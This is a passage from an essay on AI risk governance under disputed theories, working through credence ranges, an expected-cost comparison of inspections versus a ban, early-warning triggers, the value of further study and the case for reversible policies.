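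Evidence can also widen a range or leave it unchanged. If a credence lies between 10 and 50 per cent, and a result favours the claim by a factor of 4, the range becomes 31 to 80 per cent. A forecaster who starts with a range from 0 to 100 per cent will still have it after any amount of ordinary evidence. A very wide range may accurately reflect the forecaster's ignorance, but it stops them from learning. When even a range would be arbitrary, a forecaster can still list what might be wrong and how to find out. Beauchemin and Staley (2026) use historical measurements of the speed of light to argue that such inquiries are valuable even when they don't produce a number.

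### Deciding while the theories are in dispute

Touzet and colleagues propose one arrangement in which developers would model an AI system's risks, independent experts would audit the work, and regulators would compare the results with limits that society had already set. If the limit were 5 per cent, the forecast of 3 to 7.5 per cent would fall on both sides of it. The five sectors Touzet and colleagues studied, including nuclear power and aviation, all reduce this problem by combining estimated probabilities with firm guarantees against the worst events. The researchers want the same for AI but admit that developers can hardly give firm guarantees about systems whose workings they don't understand.

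Governments can sometimes choose a policy that does fairly well under each theory without settling which theory is right. Suppose one theory gives a 1 per cent chance of disaster and another gives 10 per cent, and a disaster would cost 1,000 units. Inspections would cost 14 units and halve the risk, while a ban would cost 60 units and remove it.

| Policy | Expected cost under the mild theory | Expected cost under the severe theory |
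|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 10 | 100 |
| Inspections | 19 | 64 |
| Ban | 60 | 60 |

Inspections have the lowest expected loss for anyone whose credence in the severe theory is between 20 and 91 per cent, even though they are not the best policy under either theory. Two advisers who put that credence at 30 and 80 per cent could therefore agree on inspections. But the list of theories may be incomplete. If the severe theory is true and inspectors would miss the kind of fault that causes the disaster, inspections would lead to a loss of 114 units, which is more than the loss from doing nothing.

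Another approach is to agree now on what observation would trigger a stronger policy. Agreed precursors settle what people will believe, but a trigger commits them to act, so it has to come early enough for the action to work. Suppose a company needs 12 months to install new safeguards, and must have them in place before AI's contribution to its research reaches 16 on some scale. Under a theory in which the contribution doubles every 10 months, the company can wait until it reaches 7. Under one in which it doubles every 5 months, the company must start at 3. Waiting until 7 would be too late if the faster theory is right, but starting at 3 could mean paying for safeguards more than a year before they are needed if the slower one is.

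People disagree most sharply about whether to act before the evidence is firm. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a probability that nobody can justify. Shlyakhter took nearly the opposite view of sea-level rise. He thought policy should follow the 1.8 per cent estimate rather than the 5 in a million, although the larger figure came from errors in other fields. His reasoning is persuasive when the smaller figure is known to omit a common kind of error, as it was there. It is less persuasive as a general case for acting on worrying numbers, because forecasters also wrongly predict disasters, and Friedman's officials acted too much.

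Whether to wait depends on how much the government could learn by waiting. In the example of the three policies, someone who gives each theory a 50 per cent chance should expect inspections to cost 41.5 units. If a study could show for certain which theory was true, the government would choose either no new rules or a ban, depending on the result, and the expected cost would be 35. The study is therefore worth at most 6.5 units, and if the delay would add more than that in risk, the government should start inspections at once. It could also start inspections and commission the study at the same time.

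Overconfidence can distort this calculation too. Hammitt and Shlyakhter imagine a choice between an option worth nothing and one worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between −s and s. For s above 1, the value of learning θ exactly is:

s/4 + 1/(4s) − 1/2

Let θ be the harm from a product that a regulator can either ban or allow. A regulator who believes that s is 1 will see no point in studying the product, because on that belief allowing it could never be worse than banning it. If s is really 4, the study is worth 0.56, more than half of the product's average worth. Hammitt and Shlyakhter show that overconfidence can make people overvalue research in other kinds of choice, but they expect it to make people undervalue research in many practical risk problems.

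A government that acts early should also consider which mistakes it could undo. It can lift a ban after five years but can't reverse an extinction, which favours caution where extinction is a serious possibility. This doesn't settle every case, because banning a system that would have found new medicines also leads to deaths that can't be reversed.
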